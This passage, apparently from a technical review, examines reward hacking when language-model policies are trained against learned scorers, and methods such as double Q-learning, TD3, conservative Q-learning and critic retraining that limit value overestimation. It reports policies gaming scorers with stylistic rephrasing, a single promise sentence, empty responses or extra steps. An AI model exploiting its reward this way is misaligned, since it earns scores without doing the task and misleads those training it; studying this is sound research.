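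Using only the final prediction as the reward doesn't prevent hacking either. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME 2024 problems with a learned score as the only reward. When the scorer was Skywork's, which predicts the probability of success, the reward was its final prediction. This reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4 percent. When the researchers rephrased the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics, the average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy averaged 0.246, so style accounted for about 43 percent of the gain from training.

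The second scorer checks for wrong steps, and the reward was the lowest score it gave any step. Within 100 training steps, the policy was writing only a sentence promising to solve the problem step by step, which raised the reward to 1.0 and cut accuracy to zero. The rise in the scores is stronger evidence of hacking than the low accuracy, because the problems were probably too hard for so small a policy.

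### Maximizing a learned Q-function

Q-learning is exposed to errors in another way, because it builds its training targets from the action with the highest predicted value:

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a}Q(s',a)$$

Suppose two actions both have a true value of 0.5, and each prediction is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. The larger prediction is 0.6 three times in four and 0.4 otherwise, so it averages 0.55. The same selection effect inflates the winning score in a search, but here the inflated number becomes a training target. Bootstrapping passes it back to the previous decision, where another maximum adds to it. Ten such decisions in a row could inflate the first value by 0.5. PPO's critic avoids this bias because its targets are computed from the actions the policy took.

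Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt introduced in 2010, trains two Q-functions. One picks the action and the other estimates its value. If their errors are independent, the second function's error doesn't depend on which action the first picks, so the target in the example averages 0.5. When the actions differ in true value, the target is somewhat too low on average, because the first function sometimes picks a worse action. In deep networks, the two functions are often a network and an older copy of it, so their errors are correlated and some inflation remains.

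TD3, a 2018 algorithm for robot control, trains two critics and uses the smaller prediction as the target. In the example, if the action is chosen using one critic, the smaller of the two predictions for that action averages 0.475. A slight underestimate is usually safer than an overestimate, because training a policy to maximize predicted value steers it toward overrated actions and away from underrated ones. The method works less well if both critics overrate the same action.

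Conservative Q-learning, from 2020, deals with fixed data sets, where the policy can never try an overrated action and see it fail. It adds a penalty to the usual squared error:

$$\alpha\left[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-Q(s,a_{\text{data}})\right]$$

The first term lowers the values of all actions, especially those with high predictions, and the second raises the value of the action in the data. Suppose two actions each appear in half the data and have predictions of 0.5, while a third never appears and has a prediction of 0.9. The penalty's gradient pushes the third prediction down with magnitude $0.43\alpha$ and each of the others up with magnitude $0.21\alpha$. The penalty also makes the model undervalue good actions that are rare in the data.

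This penalty is the cross-entropy of predicting the recorded action, with the Q-values as logits. As with a ranking loss, adding a constant to every Q-value leaves the penalty unchanged, so the squared error sets the overall level of the Q-values. Adding the penalty to the loss can reduce exploitation of the value model because it treats actions missing from the data differently from recorded ones. Squared error, log loss and HL-Gauss have no such term when applied only to recorded outcomes.

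### Whether the loss changes exploitability

A bounded output limits how wrong one prediction can be, which helps when $\lambda$ is below 1. Qi and colleagues' critic became stable at $\lambda=0.99$ only after they bounded its output. But bounding each prediction doesn't limit the sum of many predictions. One of Gao and colleagues' hacked solutions had a total return of 146, although no step could earn more than 1.

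*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) recommends bounding the reward in preference training by subtracting a reference response's score from the policy's score and passing the difference through a sigmoid. A difference of 2 then gives a reward of 0.88 and a difference of 6 gives 0.998, so the policy gains little by pursuing extreme scores. But the sigmoid doesn't change the order of the responses, so a bad response with the highest score gets the highest reward. The scores in *Reward Under Attack* were also bounded, and the policies still hacked them.

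Log loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes, but only on text in the training data. If the policy produces a kind of response absent from that data, training has not yet corrected the value model's prediction for it, whichever loss was used.

A ranking loss sets no upper limit on scores and doesn't determine the constant added to all of them. If scores are summed over steps, adding 1 to every score leaves the loss unchanged but gives the policy another point for each extra step, so it can raise its total by adding steps. When training only compares next steps from the same prefix, the constant cancels, but the size of the gaps between scores still matters. Agrawal and colleagues use the standard result that, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for leaving the starting policy, the best policy multiplies each step's original probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$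 is the step's score. At $\beta=0.1$, overrating a wrong step by 0.5 multiplies its odds relative to a correct step by about 148. A ranking loss that keeps widening the gaps can increase the effect of such errors.

Low quantiles of the return are of little use for making a policy cautious when rewards are right-or-wrong. The tenth percentile, for example, is 0 for every prefix with a value below 0.9. A low quantile of the estimated success rate would be more informative.

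As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to train the same policy against fixed scorers that differ only in the loss used to train them. *Start Classifying* doesn't test resistance to hacking, because at $\lambda=1$ the policy gains nothing by exploiting the critic.

Scorers that are equally accurate at selecting solutions can differ in how safe they are to train against. In the closest test of this, Gadetsky and colleagues trained two step scorers on the same solutions with the same base model. One learned from human labels. The other learned, without labels, to place the first error where a language model's token probabilities suggested it was. When picking one of eight solutions, they had average accuracies of 60.0 and 60.1 percent. Each was then used as the only reward for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training with the first scorer collapsed within 50 updates, while training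 with the second lasted for the whole run of 532 updates with no sign of reward hacking.

To find the cause, they trained a third scorer using the first one's supervised method and the second one's labels. A general-purpose 7-billion-parameter policy had learned to write empty responses when trained against the first scorer. When trained against the third, it wrote a complete solution as one long step. The type of hacking therefore depended more on the labels than on the training method, although this test covered only one policy and did not compare squared error, log loss and ranking.

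### Retraining on fresh outcomes

A PPO critic keeps learning from the current policy's attempts, so it can correct errors that a fixed scorer would keep for the whole run. In the two-step example at $\lambda=0$, training favours the weak step because the critic overrates it by 0.45, more than the true difference of 0.25 between the steps. As the policy takes the weak step more often, the critic trains on more of that step's failures. If each batch removes a tenth of the remaining error, training favours the good step again after six batches.

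Reward models can learn from fresh data too. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes Cooper, which trains the reward model together with the policy. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, fine-tuning a scorer on adversarial examples made it more robust on problems it had not seen. The study's controls suggest that this gain came from the fine-tuning itself, not from how the examples were collected.

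The loss affects how quickly training on new outcomes corrects the critic's errors. With a sigmoid output, log loss corrects a confident mistake much faster than squared error does, so the critic may stop overrating a kind of text before the policy has moved far towards it. This advantage disappears without new outcomes, because the policy's failed attempts never enter the critic's training data.

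Retraining the value model on fresh outcomes requires a source of correct labels. If a program can check every attempt, training can use the check as the reward and the value model only as a baseline, so exploiting the value model's errors doesn't increase the reward. Retraining matters most when checking every attempt would take too many resources, or when responses are long enough that the lower variance from a smaller $\lambda$ outweighs the added bias.
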